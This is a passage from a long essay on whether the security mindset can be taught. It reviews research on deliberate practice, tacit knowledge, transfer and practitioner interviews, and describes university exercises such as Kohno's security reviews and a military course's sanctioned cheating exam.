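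After discarding such results, Ericsson and Harwell put the share explained by deliberate and purposeful practice at 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after correcting for measurement error. The correction is reasonable in principle, because faulty memories of practice weaken any correlation with performance, but its size depends heavily on how faulty the memories are assumed to be. Ericsson and Harwell chose a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent estimates. Hambrick and colleagues had earlier used 0.8 for chess and music. Under the standard formula, changing only this value to 0.8 would reduce the 61 per cent to about 46.

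The critics answered that Ericsson had changed his definition of deliberate practice. According to Hambrick and colleagues, he sometimes wrote that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that performers could design it themselves. In a commentary on the meta-analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including several of his own that he had cited in favour of deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, maintained that the same five criteria had always defined it. But in the Berlin study, he and his colleagues had measured hours of solitary practice, apparently without asking who designed the exercises. When Macnamara and Maitra asked about teacher-designed practice separately, it explained 23 per cent of the variance, no more than solitary practice did.

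The argument over definitions matters for the security mindset because Ericsson's strict definition requires a field whose teachers already know which exercises work. Violin teachers have had centuries to learn this. If Severance is right that no textbook sets out how to acquire the security mindset, then hardly anyone has practised it deliberately in the strict sense, and a poor result from existing courses would not show that practice fails. The Cleveland result is more encouraging for people who have to set their own exercises, although those violinists had at least ten years of experience, most of it with teachers, from which to learn which exercises are useful.

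### What experts cannot say

A teacher can only set good exercises for skills that somebody has identified. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, he explained that cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, in a curve whose sharpness, for a given lean, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it would not teach a beginner to ride.

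The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

Written instruction might still be able to pass on a skill like the security mindset. Some knowledge is missing from the page only because nobody has written it down yet, perhaps because nobody has noticed that it matters. Collins later described such a case in *Changing Order* (1985). Certain wires in the laser had to be short, which the early builders did not realise. Someone who copied the layout of a working machine would get short wires by accident, while someone who worked from a circuit diagram might not, since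 circuit diagrams do not show length. Once a physicist had identified the problem, it could be explained in a single sentence. Written instruction would fail only for knowledge like how to balance on a bicycle, where the rule is available in full but reading it does not help.

*Cognitive task analysis* is a set of methods for identifying knowledge that experts use but don't state. An interviewer typically asks an expert to describe one difficult case rather than general principles, and goes through it step by step, asking what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what a novice would have missed. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who cared for premature babies in this way. Experienced nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before tests confirmed it, but tended to call this intuition. When they described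 particular babies, they mentioned specific signs, some of which were not in the medical literature at the time.

Ericsson and Harwell likewise note that experts can think aloud, when asked, as they plan and evaluate their performance. An interviewer could ask a security consultant like Kelsey, who found major problems by his second or third question, to think aloud and to explain what in the designer's first answer prompted his next question. The answers might yield something like the list of prompts with examples that Maxwell wanted. They would need checking, however, because people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their decision. Researchers could then test whether the prompts help beginners find more flaws.

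Some of the skill would probably still be hard to convey in writing. A nurse can write that a sick baby's colour is slightly off, but a trainee has to see a number of babies before the sentence means much. Similarly, a consultant might write "pursue anything odd" and be unable to say which of 50 oddities is worth an afternoon's work. Books would then not be enough to teach the skill, but that would not mean it is innate. The laboratories in Collins's study learned to build the laser by dealing with people who knew how.

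### Why attack is easier to practise than defence

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting judgements that experts cannot explain. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert relies on go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback. An expert's confidence is not evidence that either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and similar professionals.

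Breaking a login page with a planted flaw meets both conditions. Suppose an instructor builds a page that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. A student types a stray quotation mark and gets a database error. She guesses that the page is treating her text as part of the command, so she writes an entry that makes the command's test always true, and the page logs her in without a password. The page reacts the same way each time, and programmers make the same mistake on other pages, so what she learns will be useful again. She sees within seconds whether an entry worked and can try dozens in an hour. If she finds nothing in that hour, she knows she missed the flaw, because the instructor planted one, whereas a real page might not have had a flaw to find.

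Now suppose she designs a login page and judges it safe. If she is wrong, she may hear nothing, just as if she were right, because nobody attacks the page or because an intruder takes care to go unnoticed. She might learn of the mistake years later, after she has changed jobs and forgotten why she thought the design was sound.

A designer who waits to hear about break-ins may learn little about her judgement. Suppose she declares 20 systems safe, but ten have serious flaws, and each flawed system has a 5 per cent chance per year of a break-in that somebody discovers and reports to her. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that she hears of none in the first year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If she hears of none, her record looks the same as if all 20 systems were sound.

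Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor who believed he could predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and his predictions kept coming true. A designer whose system goes unattacked for ten years may likewise come to trust methods that have never been tested. Defence is also less regular than attack on a fixed page, because attackers change their methods when a defence starts to work.

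Consistent with this account, Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. They rated predictability by how much the situation can change while someone is acting, so the match with computer security is loose. Still, the attackers a designer has to anticipate do change, whereas a login page stays the same while a student works on it.

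Musicians have a further advantage over designers, because they can hear the difference between the sound they wanted and the one they produced. This ability takes time to develop. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings in which children aged seven to nine, practising alone, did not recognise their mistakes and played through each piece a few times with essentially no improvement. Similarly, a novice who reviews her own design may gain little from repeating the review, because she would probably not have made a false assumption if she could recognise it.

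Expertise research therefore predicts that courses will produce competent attackers sooner than competent defenders. It also offers an alternative to Yudkowsky's suspicion that many people cannot think in the way deep security requires. Perhaps few people learn to redesign a system around fewer assumptions because hardly anyone gets prompt feedback on their attempts. A teacher could test the two explanations by supplying that feedback, for instance by having other people attack each student's design immediately, or by using old designs whose failures are already known. A design that survives a week of attacks by classmates may still be unsafe, but students would discover some of their errors while they still remembered making them.

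### Whether the habit travels

Schneier wants people to apply the security mindset to shops, laws and advertisements, but experts' skills usually transfer much less widely. According to Ericsson and colleagues' summary of the research, experts who are very fast in their own field are not unusually fast on general tests of speed. They remember material from their field far better than other people do, but their memory for it is ordinary when the material is arranged at random, such as chess pieces in random positions. The student who learned to recall 79 digits could recall no more letters than before training.

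Psychologists use the term *far transfer* for cases where training in one activity improves performance in a very different one. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), reviewed research on whether chess, music and memory training improve children's and adults' wider abilities. Some studies reported gains, but these tended to shrink towards zero in better-designed experiments, particularly those that gave the comparison group another engaging activity. These results give little reason to expect that a course in attacking web pages will make anyone generally more perceptive.

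To apply the security mindset to a pharmacy, a student has to recognise that a question she has used before is worth asking again, which is a narrower skill than general ability. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this kind of recognition in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They gave people a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road, so he sent small groups down many roads to meet at the fortress. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most people found this solution when given a hint to use the story, but far fewer thought of the story by themselves.

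The result closely matches the difference between finding flaws when asked and noticing them unprompted. A student trained on web applications might do quite well at finding flaws at a pharmacy counter if someone told her to look for them, but she might not notice them while collecting her own prescription.

In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to transfer a solution to a new problem after comparing two different stories with the same structure. A teacher could ask students to compare the ant farm, SmartWater and the car dealership. From these, students can work out the general question of what a system accepts as proof and who else could supply it. A course that covers only web pages gives them less chance to see that the question applies elsewhere.

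To find out whether students look for security flaws without being told to, a researcher would have to put a flaw in a task that seems to be about something else, such as proofreading a pharmacy's instructions to new staff, and see who mentions it.

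## How practitioners describe acquiring it

For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the researchers' minimal description of the mindset, drawn from earlier writing. They looked for recurring themes in the interviews and divided the mindset into three connected aspects. *Monitoring* is watching for possible security anomalies. *Investigating* is looking deeper into an anomaly to see whether a flaw is behind it. *Evaluating* is judging how much that flaw matters in its wider setting.

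The student at the car dealership monitored when she noticed the surname check, investigated when she worked out how to abuse it, and evaluated when she asked whether it made sense despite that. Someone else might be good at only one of these. A programmer might find the flaw in any login page a colleague asks her to check, but never think to check one without being asked. Another might notice many oddities but treat each one as an emergency.

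According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, the three aspects of the security mindset develop in different ways. If so, a course could make students much better at investigating but do little for their monitoring. Padmos's objection to a single mindset also implies that training in one area may not carry over to another, but he proposed separate attitudes for separate jobs, whereas these three aspects are connected parts of one way of thinking. Because they are connected, teaching one might still improve another. A student who often finds real flaws when asked to investigate may start to notice more anomalies unprompted, because she has learned that they are worth pursuing, though interviews cannot test whether this happens.

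The main difficulty is that the researchers selected people who already saw themselves as having the mindset. Suppose 90 per cent of everyone who works with computers took gadgets apart as a child. About 19 of 21 interviewees would then remember doing so, and a reader might conclude that it helped produce the mindset, even though it was just as common among people who never acquired it. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to interview people who had done the same things without acquiring the mindset. Identifying with a description is also weaker evidence of a skill than finding flaws when tested. The description came from existing literature, so it may have favoured people whose experience resembled what Schneier and others had already written.

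The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Schoenmakers and colleagues found none of these disadvantages in the earlier literature, though a commenter on Schneier's essay had feared something like the pressure on mental health. The 21 interviewees would not have included anyone who had left the profession because of such pressures, so the interviews may understate the harm. Teachers who want students to notice flaws everywhere should therefore consider whether those students will be able to stop.

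### Noticing without a prompt

Monitoring is hard to study because a question about security prompts people to think about security. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) partly avoided this problem when they interviewed 20 computer science students at one British university for *I Don't Know Too Much About It*. Their advertisements invited students to talk about software development, particularly how to prioritise requirements, and avoided words related to security or privacy. Ten of the 20 students had taken a computer security course, and some of the 20 had worked in industry.

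The interviewer asked each student to imagine a new app for group discussions in class and to list its features on paper. Only afterwards did the interviewer ask which features concerned security or privacy. Most students had thought of such things as calendars, assignments and recordings of classes. Four had raised security or privacy in their initial plans:

| Student | Security course? | What the student raised |
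|---|---|---|
| A master's student | Yes | The ethics of student privacy |
| A doctoral student in cryptography | Yes | Encrypted connections, and attacks through any place where users can enter text |
| A master's student aged 37 | Yes | Leaks of users' information |
| A master's student who had worked as a developer | No | Privacy, and whether the university would host the data itself |

Three of the ten students who had taken a security course brought up security, compared with one of the ten who had not. This is very weak evidence that the courses helped. If they made no difference and the same four students would have brought it up anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers also did not ask what the courses had covered, and students who already think about security are more likely to choose a course in it, or a doctorate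 in cryptography. The stronger finding is that seven of the ten students who had taken a course did not bring up security when planning an app that would hold their classmates' data.

Some of the seven may have thought about security without writing it down, since the interviewer had asked for features and many programmers do not think of security as one. One student who had taken a course, but was not among the four, said later that he assumed security was part of every request and that developers had to take care of privacy at every step. Either he took this so much for granted that he left it out, or he sincerely believed it but did not think of it while planning. A researcher could not tell which from a list of features, but could find out by asking him to build part of the app and examining the code.

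Other students thought that security was someone else's job. A doctoral student who had taken a security course said that a software engineer who receives a list of requirements doesn't need to care about anything outside it. Others assigned responsibility to the operating system, the company or a dedicated security team. Tahaei and colleagues compare this to a game of hot potato and note that other researchers have seen the same attitude in professional developers. A student with this view might find plenty of flaws if an employer asked for them. Making security part of what she has to deliver would probably change her behaviour more than telling her more about attacks.

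The researchers concluded that students' attitudes resemble those of professionals and may therefore form early. That is plausible, but they did not follow anyone from university into work, and several of their students had already worked as programmers or interns. They recommended giving students secure-by-default example code and tools that check for common mistakes as they write programs. Such tools would give students the immediate feedback they rarely get on security, at least for the mistakes the tools can detect.

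*Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* gives a more favourable picture of developers. It covers discussions of phishing on two question-and-answer sites. Phishing is the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into giving away passwords and other secrets. The researchers found developers who questioned assumptions, thought adversarially and considered how the parts of a system work together, and concluded that developers were already in the correct mindset. But developers who discuss phishing have already noticed that it is a problem, so the finding is weak evidence about people who never thought to ask. Such people made up most of the sample in the student interviews.

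### Imagining an attacker

The student interviews also contain evidence about evaluating, because judging how much a flaw matters requires some idea of who might exploit it. Halfway through, the interviewer asked the students to write down words they associated with computer security. Two could not think of any, and the others wrote between 2 and 19. The most common word, "privacy", came from only 40 per cent of the students.

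Their ideas of attackers varied just as much. One student admitted that his image of hackers came from Hollywood. Others described people who show off what they learned in class, thieves who sell stolen identities, governments that pursue important targets, and trained specialists who break into systems for hire. Tahaei and colleagues note that an earlier researcher found the same four types in the beliefs of home users.

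Each type of attacker exists, and a person who thinks of only one will misjudge some risks. One student said she had little to fear from viruses because she was a very boring computer user who did her courses and watched films. This would be reasonable if attackers chose interesting victims one at a time. Another student ran a server at home and could see from its records that automated programs were constantly trying to get in. Such programs can attack a computer whether or not its owner is interesting. The cryptography student used a still broader definition, in which the attacker is any program that could possibly be written. Like Yudkowsky's calculation about rare inputs, that definition removes the need to guess anyone's motives.

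One of the four students who had raised security unprompted later recalled a leak of bank records that included balances and transactions. He did not consider it much of a problem for himself, but thought it would trouble people who received money from hidden sources. However, a fraudster could use the same records to call an honest customer, list her recent purchases, and convince her that the bank was calling. The student had thought of leaks when planning his own app, but he appears to have underestimated the harm one could do. A single interview remark is thin evidence, but it fits the idea that monitoring and evaluating can develop separately.

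The one student who raised privacy without having taken a course had also thought about how to remove flaws from many programs at once. He called it an atrocity that people still write programs in C, an old programming language with functions such as *gets*, which copies whatever a user types into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits. A programmer who uses *gets* has to assume that nobody will ever type too much. Changing to a language without such functions removes that assumption from every program, so his complaint is an example of what Yudkowsky calls deep security. He had worked in industry and may have picked up the idea there.

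### The same method with different experience

In *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed software testers and hackers about how they find vulnerabilities and how they learned to do it. Testers check a program before its release, usually for the company that makes it. The hackers in the study worked legally, looking for vulnerabilities in other people's software and often collecting a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting them.

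Both groups described much the same process. They gather information about a program, learn how it works, identify where it accepts outside input, and try things there until something looks wrong. The researchers attributed the hackers' greater success with vulnerabilities largely to the experience they brought to each step. Testers had learned mostly on the job, from the kinds of faults that turned up in their employers' products. Hackers had come across a wider range of vulnerabilities by working on many different programs, taking part in hacking exercises, and reading or hearing about other hackers' findings.

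A tester and a hacker might both type a very long name into a form and see the program crash. The tester might report that long names cause a crash. A hacker who has read about similar crashes may suspect that the extra letters have overwritten neighbouring memory, and try to choose letters that the computer will run as instructions. Both have taken the same steps up to the crash, but only the hacker recognises the flaw. This agrees with Maxwell's guess that professionals absorb rules of thumb by seeing many flaws. It also suggests that a course which teaches only the steps of an investigation will leave out most of what distinguishes the better investigators.

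The hackers' wider experience might be partly a result of their aptitude, as with the Berlin violinists. Since bounty programmes pay for results, people who tried hacking and found nothing would mostly have given up before a researcher could interview them. The comparison still makes it less likely that testers miss vulnerabilities because they search in a fundamentally different way from hackers.

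### Judgements that come before reasons

Some practitioners say they cannot fully explain how they find flaws. A former security consultant, writing as daozaich in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, said his method was to go straight to a system's failure modes and trade-offs. He said that a good intuition for what is impossible quickly leads to failures the designer did not know about. He then criticised how websites handle passwords, warning that his criticism came from aesthetics and intuition, and that the attack scenarios he went on to list were rationalisations after the fact, though still true.

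His target was a design that stores only salted hashes, the last and best in Yudkowsky's series. The user's browser still sends the password itself at each login, so the website's server holds it in memory for a moment, where a bug such as Heartbleed could expose it. As a first improvement, he proposed that the server send the browser the salt and a random number that it will never use again. If *H* is a one-way hash function, the browser computes

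*s* = *H*(password, salt) and *r* = *H*(random number, *s*)

and sends back only *r*. The server has already stored *s*, so it can compute *r* for itself and compare the two. It never receives the password, and an eavesdropper who copies *r* cannot use it again, because the next login will involve a different random number.

The change removes one assumption but brings back another, that nobody will steal the file of stored values. Anyone who does has *s*, which is all a browser needs to compute *r*, and can log in as any user. Hashing had originally prevented this. The consultant himself raised the problem with a more elaborate version of his scheme, giving the example of a dishonest administrator who takes the file. In his next design, the browser turns the username, the site's address and the password into a pair of mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. The server stores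 only the public key, which lets it check that the browser has the private key but not impersonate the user. A thief who copies the file would then have to guess passwords, which is impractical if they are strong.

The consultant was looking for weaknesses in his own proposals, which Yudkowsky's inventor could not do with Fast XOR. He did not say how he had learned to do this. An interviewer using cognitive task analysis to find out might conclude that he found the weakness by going through the list of attacks, when he had sensed it first. A beginner without his intuition could still check each attack on the list, but the list would not include whatever first made him suspicious of the design.

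Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues at Kansas State University tried to acquire this kind of knowledge by doing the work, much as Collins's physicists learned to build a laser from people who had already built one. They studied security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for signs of an attack and respond to what they find. Analysts are busy, have reason to distrust outsiders, and may recognise a false alarm at once without being able to say how. So computer science students trained in anthropological fieldwork took jobs as analysts and kept notes on what they had to learn, as *An Anthropological Approach to Studying CSIRTs* (2014) describes.

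The students also wrote software to help with tasks they had come to understand, and the analysts used it. This tested the students' understanding in a way that interviews do not. If a researcher has misunderstood how analysts decide which alerts to pursue, a tool based on that misunderstanding will give poor results, and the analysts will soon complain. A successful tool shows that the researcher has made at least some of the analysts' tacit knowledge explicit, though it does not capture the judgements they still make themselves.

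*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), a later paper by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, described how a workplace can prevent people from learning. Managers gave little freedom to analysts whose skills they doubted. These analysts had to follow set procedures and could not try new approaches, so they learned little, and their managers continued to doubt their skills. The researchers thought the cycle could also run the other way, with greater trust leading to more varied work and better skills. If they are right, an analyst can spend years monitoring for a living without getting much better at it, which fits Ericsson and colleagues' observation that paid work often makes poor practice.

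The fieldwork avoids one weakness of the interviews, because a researcher who starts as a novice can record what she finds difficult before she forgets the difficulty. But she is observing a few workplaces and, to some extent, herself. The analyst's job is also narrower than the security mindset. An analyst mainly has to recognise attacks on an existing system, and could do this very well without ever questioning its design.

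### A forgotten internship

An internet forum commenter's recollection comes closer to describing how someone might teach the mindset on purpose. The commenter had believed for years that it was fairly easy to acquire, and that people who could not manage even a little of it were probably lazy. During a discussion of whether it could be taught, the commenter remembered being trained in it during an internship many years earlier.

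The interns first learned some cryptography. An instructor then gave a convincing, non-mathematical explanation of why a scheme would be very hard to break, and broke it in front of them. Some of the attacks used information theory. Others used physical access to the hardware, contrary to an assumption in the explanation, or *side channels*, which are information a device leaks as it works, such as how long it takes to answer.

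A password check shows how a side channel can defeat a persuasive argument. Suppose a device accepts eight-character passwords drawn from 95 symbols. There are 95⁸ possible passwords, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, so guessing seems hopeless if the device reveals only whether a guess is right. But if the device compares the characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who can measure the delay can try each symbol in the first position, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. This takes at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses, plus repetitions to make the timings reliable.

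After the demonstrations, the interns had to break things themselves. They began by brainstorming all the ways something might fail, alongside other capable people doing the same. The employer also applied the lesson to the interns' own safety. It warned them that foreign governments had reasons to want access to its hardware, and told them about an employee who always got into her car on the passenger side. There were armed guards along the road to work.

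Much of this matches what research on expertise recommends. The interns saw specific false assumptions exposed, practised on problems where an attack either worked or did not, and met the same way of thinking in two very different settings. They also heard explanations designed to convince them. An exercise that tells students at the start that a scheme is weak gives them no practice in doubting a persuasive argument.

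The commenter was guessing which parts had mattered, and nobody had tested the interns before or after. Because of the lapse of memory, a researcher who interviewed this person a week earlier would probably have heard that the mindset comes easily to anyone who makes an effort. Some of the professionals who feel that they have always thought this way may likewise have forgotten who taught them. People can also mistakenly credit a course with a habit they already had.

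Another participant in the discussion asked how many interns had failed to pick the mindset up, and whether the employer had selected people who seemed likely to. The commenter guessed that none had dropped out, but only because keeping a struggling intern for the full 12 weeks would have been cheaper than removing one, so an intern could have finished without learning much. Candidates needed a referral, and the commenter had got one ahead of a clearly more intelligent acquaintance, perhaps because someone could tell which of the two was more likely to learn this skill. The commenter accepted that the internship might only have brought out something already present. To find out, the employer would have had to give the same training to people without a referral and test both groups before and after.

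## Classroom exercises in cheating and attacking everyday systems

An employer can give interns 12 weeks to break things, but a university teacher has a few hours a week with students who have mostly done well by giving the answers their teachers expected. Wolff argued that teachers find it hard to reward a troublemaking instinct in a course with clear objectives and a marking scheme, and that exercises that try to are "few and far between". Graduates of the security programme she taught on at the Rochester Institute of Technology often said they had got more out of clubs and competitions than coursework. A few teachers have nevertheless published exercises in enough detail for others to copy.

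### The security review

Tadayoshi Kohno made the security mindset an explicit goal of his undergraduate computer security course at the University of Washington. The student who questioned the surname check at the car dealership was one of his. His main exercise is the *security review*, a short written assessment of how somebody might attack a product. In spring 2007, students all reviewed the same kind of device, a future gaming system that would read electrical signals from the player's brain. From early 2008 they chose their own subjects and published the results on a public blog. Kohno's instructions, which he posted there alongside the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*, amount to these steps:

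1. Choose a new product, or a class of products such as implanted medical devices, and summarise it in a paragraph or two.
2. Name at least two assets, meaning things worth protecting, and explain why it matters to protect them.
3. Name at least two possible adversaries and what each might do.
4. Name at least two weaknesses that might let them do it.
5. Describe defences, including any the product may already have.
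6. Judge how serious the risks are, and discuss wider issues such as ethics.
7. Draw conclusions and publish the review.

Teaching staff at the University of Washington have used an aeroplane as a worked example. The assets are the aircraft and the lives of its passengers. The adversaries include terrorists, the ground crew, a supplier and the pilot. They might seize the plane physically or interfere with its electronics, perhaps through the on-board Wi-Fi or a USB connection. The example shows why students list adversaries before defences. Someone who considered only terrorists might recommend a stronger cockpit door, which would not stop a hostile pilot and could keep everyone else out.

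These steps give beginners a method, which Yudkowsky's inventor may have lacked. Students also have to write down who the attackers are and what they are after, which partly addresses Shostack's complaint that most people told to think like an attacker don't know what an attacker wants.

Two of Kohno's rules made it harder to do the exercise lazily. Students who guessed how a product worked had to say so and make clear that they were reviewing "something like" the product. Two students could review the same product, but the later one had to cite the earlier review and add something new, such as another attack or defence, so only the first to post could rely on the obvious attack.

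Students had to contribute to the blog every week for ten weeks. At least two contributions had to be security reviews and at least two had to be articles on current events, while the rest could be thoughtful comments on other students' work. In an article, a student explained why a recent security failure had happened and how people could have prevented it. Articles have one advantage over reviews because the failure is known to be real, whereas a student who lists on-board Wi-Fi as a weakness of an aeroplane will probably never find out whether she was right.

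In spring 2025, Kohno's department at the University of Washington was still setting the review, which has nine one-point questions in *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*. Two new questions ask who would benefit from the technology and whom it would harm if it worked exactly as intended. Students now submit a document for marking instead of publishing their reviews. Kohno had announced a move from the blog to a forum in 2010, in *UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog*. The instructions don't require students to verify that a potential weakness is real. That keeps a large class from probing other people's products, but a marker can usually tell a student only whether her attack is plausible. If Ericsson and colleagues are right that people barely improve without adequate feedback, this limited feedback is the exercise's main defect.

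According to the University of Washington's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, teachers often assign the review early in the term and sometimes assign it again later with a different technology. They could easily check for improvement by having someone score both sets without knowing which came first. Higher scores on the later reviews would not prove that students had acquired the mindset, since they would also have learned what graders reward, but unchanged scores would suggest that they had not improved.

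### Noticing things between classes

Kohno wanted students to develop the security mindset as well as write competent reviews. In 2008 he asked them to imagine an advertisement for a new product called the Miracle Foo. Most people would first think that they can't wait to use it, while someone with the security mindset would wonder how to subvert it. He told students that the second reaction is not natural for most people but that the blog would help them develop it. He added that some of what he taught about particular technologies would be out of date in ten years, but that students could apply the security mindset to whatever replaced them.

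The 2025 homework compares learning the security mindset to learning French by moving to France, and suggests that students may start thinking about security while walking the dog or eating breakfast. Because the homework prompts students to think about security, it cannot show whether they do so unprompted. The weekly blog may have come closer to encouraging this everyday habit, since students who needed something to write about had a reason to read the news with security in mind.

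A teacher at Carleton College in Minnesota kept only this part of the exercise. In autumn 2024, *Practicing your security mindset* required students to read one of Schneier's essays and then post two observations in a Slack channel, one before the midterm break on 21 October and another before classes ended on 20 November. A sentence or two was usually enough, and the teacher asked students to share even simple, unspectacular ideas.

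Carleton's exercise is the most direct attempt in this section to train what Schoenmakers and colleagues call monitoring. Students get no product or list of headings, so they have to find an oddity themselves. The low standard probably helps, because students who expect to be marked on ingenuity might discard the small anomalies that Felten thought worth remembering. But two posts in a term is very little practice, and a student who forgets the assignment can look around her room on the evening of the deadline until she finds something, which is searching on request rather than monitoring. The teacher could get some idea of which students are doing from the times of their posts. If nearly all the posts arrive on the last day, students are probably not noticing much in between.

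Kohno's department has also tried to widen the range of systems students examine. In the first lecture of autumn 2017, the University of Washington's *CSE 484 In-Class Worksheet #1* (2017) told students to choose a system, identify the assumptions behind it and look for ways to break them. The suggested systems included the rules of etiquette, a car lock and a voting machine. Gick and Holyoak's finding about comparing different cases supports this variety.

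### Science fiction and overlooked users

Two later assignments at Washington addressed gaps that the teachers saw in ordinary threat modelling. In *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, Kohno and Johnson (2011) argued that threat modelling works only if a person knows to apply it, and that people designing a new technology may not realise that it needs any security. They also thought that a technically sound threat model could miss how people would react to a defence. Their example was a proposal to tattoo a password on patients with wireless medical implants, so that doctors could always get access in an emergency. Patients can never lose the password, but the tattoo may remind some of them of the concentration camps, and it cannot help those who refuse it.

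Brian David Johnson, who worked at Intel, had been using science fiction to help engineers imagine how people would live with their inventions, and the course adopted his method in early 2010. Students worked in groups of up to three and chose an emerging technology that interacted with people in complicated ways and that someone might want to attack. One suggested subject was a monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's glucose levels over the internet. Kohno and Johnson asked what would happen if the parent were abusive, if a bug made a healthy child appear to be in danger, or if the child wanted to sneak a cookie. Students who think only of distant hackers will miss the abusive parent, who is authorized to use the system.

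Each group outlined a story rather than writing it in full, because the teachers thought students learned most from the planning. The outline covered the characters and their world, an unexpected effect of the technology, the consequences, what would fix the problem, and what might happen after that. Students also wrote two or three pages on how their understanding of the security issues had changed. In *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, Johnson and Kohno told the class that they considered thinking about the adversary and the broader context one of the most important skills in the course.

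Kohno and Johnson judged the project a success from students' comments and their own impressions, but did not report a test. They described two problems. Some students had not expected creative writing in an advanced computer science course, and learned the details only after the deadline to drop the class. A story also has room for only one or two issues, so a group might explore those well and neglect the rest. The department now uses the assignment only occasionally.

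A controlled experiment did test the other addition. Kohno, his colleague Franziska Roesner and two psychologists suspected that students who write about "the user" imagine someone like a typical designer, whom the researchers call the default persona. A student could then write a tidy threat model that overlooks everyone who faces different dangers. In *A Scalable Inclusive Security Intervention to Center Marginalized & Vulnerable Populations* (Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues, 2023), students in two successive terms wrote a threat model for an augmented reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view, and then repeated the exercise. Before the second attempt, some lab groups read that people often give different answers when they reconsider a question. The other groups read about products designed for only some people, such as crash-test dummies modelled on adult men, and were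 prompted to consider people whom engineers might not normally think about.

| Term | Named at least one marginalised or vulnerable group after the prompt | Named one after simply repeating the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 50.9% of 53 students | 15.6% of 64 students |
| Winter 2023 | 36.5% of 63 students | 2.2% of 45 students |

The researchers randomly assigned whole lab groups, and students within a group may have influenced one another's answers, so the figures are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent answers. But the difference is large and appeared under two different teachers. It is also easy to explain, because the prompt told students what to look for and they answered immediately, much like the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment who solved the tumour problem after a hint. Some students may have borrowed from the examples, one of which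 was about phones that parents share with children. In autumn, the share of students who mentioned children or others unable to consent rose from 2 to 34 per cent after the prompt. Mentions of the category that includes disabled people also rose, from 4 to 19 per cent, although none of the three examples was about disability.

Sim and colleagues planned a similar exercise for later in the term, but too few students came to class for the results to be usable. It is therefore unknown whether any students who read the prompt in the first week still thought of overlooked users later without it. Even right after reading it, about half the students in autumn and nearly two thirds in winter named none.

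### One hundred digits of pi

In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (2011), Gregory Conti of the US Military Academy and James Caroland of US Cyber Command described an exam from the first run of a government course on cyber warfare. They wanted students to stop censoring their own ideas. The title comes from a *Star Trek* training exercise designed to be unwinnable, which Captain Kirk wins by reprogramming the simulation.

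Earlier in the course, students had warmed up with the question "What are the alternative uses of a fork?", which Conti and Caroland took from a documentary appearance by the hacker Dan Kaminsky. Unlike most exam questions, it is open-ended. To get beyond the first few answers, a student has to ignore the fork's purpose and think of it as a thin piece of metal with a handle and four points. An attacker similarly looks past a login form's intended use. The students also learned to pick small padlocks.

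The teachers then announced an exam in which students would have to write out the first 100 digits of pi from memory. According to Boing Boing's *Students assigned to cheat on exam use doctored Little Brother cover* (2012), the students had 24 hours to prepare. When they protested, Conti and Caroland explained that they expected everyone to cheat, alone or together, rather than learn the digits. Anyone they caught would fail, and the most creative and effective method would win a prize.

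They caught none of the 20 students. Several hid slips of paper under their keyboards. One wrote the digits in Mandarin Chinese and left them in plain view. Another put them on a slide between two black slides, so that one key press would blank the screen. The runner-up copied his desk nameplate, with the answers in small print on the side facing him, and had a doctored drink can as a backup. The winner printed a false cover for one of the course books, replacing some of the text with digits in the same colour, typeface and size, and attached it lightly with hair spray.

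Two students attacked the paperwork and the marking. One had noticed that the teachers rarely handed out answer sheets, so he wrote the digits on a blank sheet beforehand and turned it in. The other learned the first ten digits and made up the remaining 90, betting correctly that nobody would check them all. When Schneier wrote about the exam in 2012, a reader pointed out that a little checking would have defeated this. Each invented digit has a one in ten chance of being right, so if a marker checked three of them, all three would be right only one time in a thousand.

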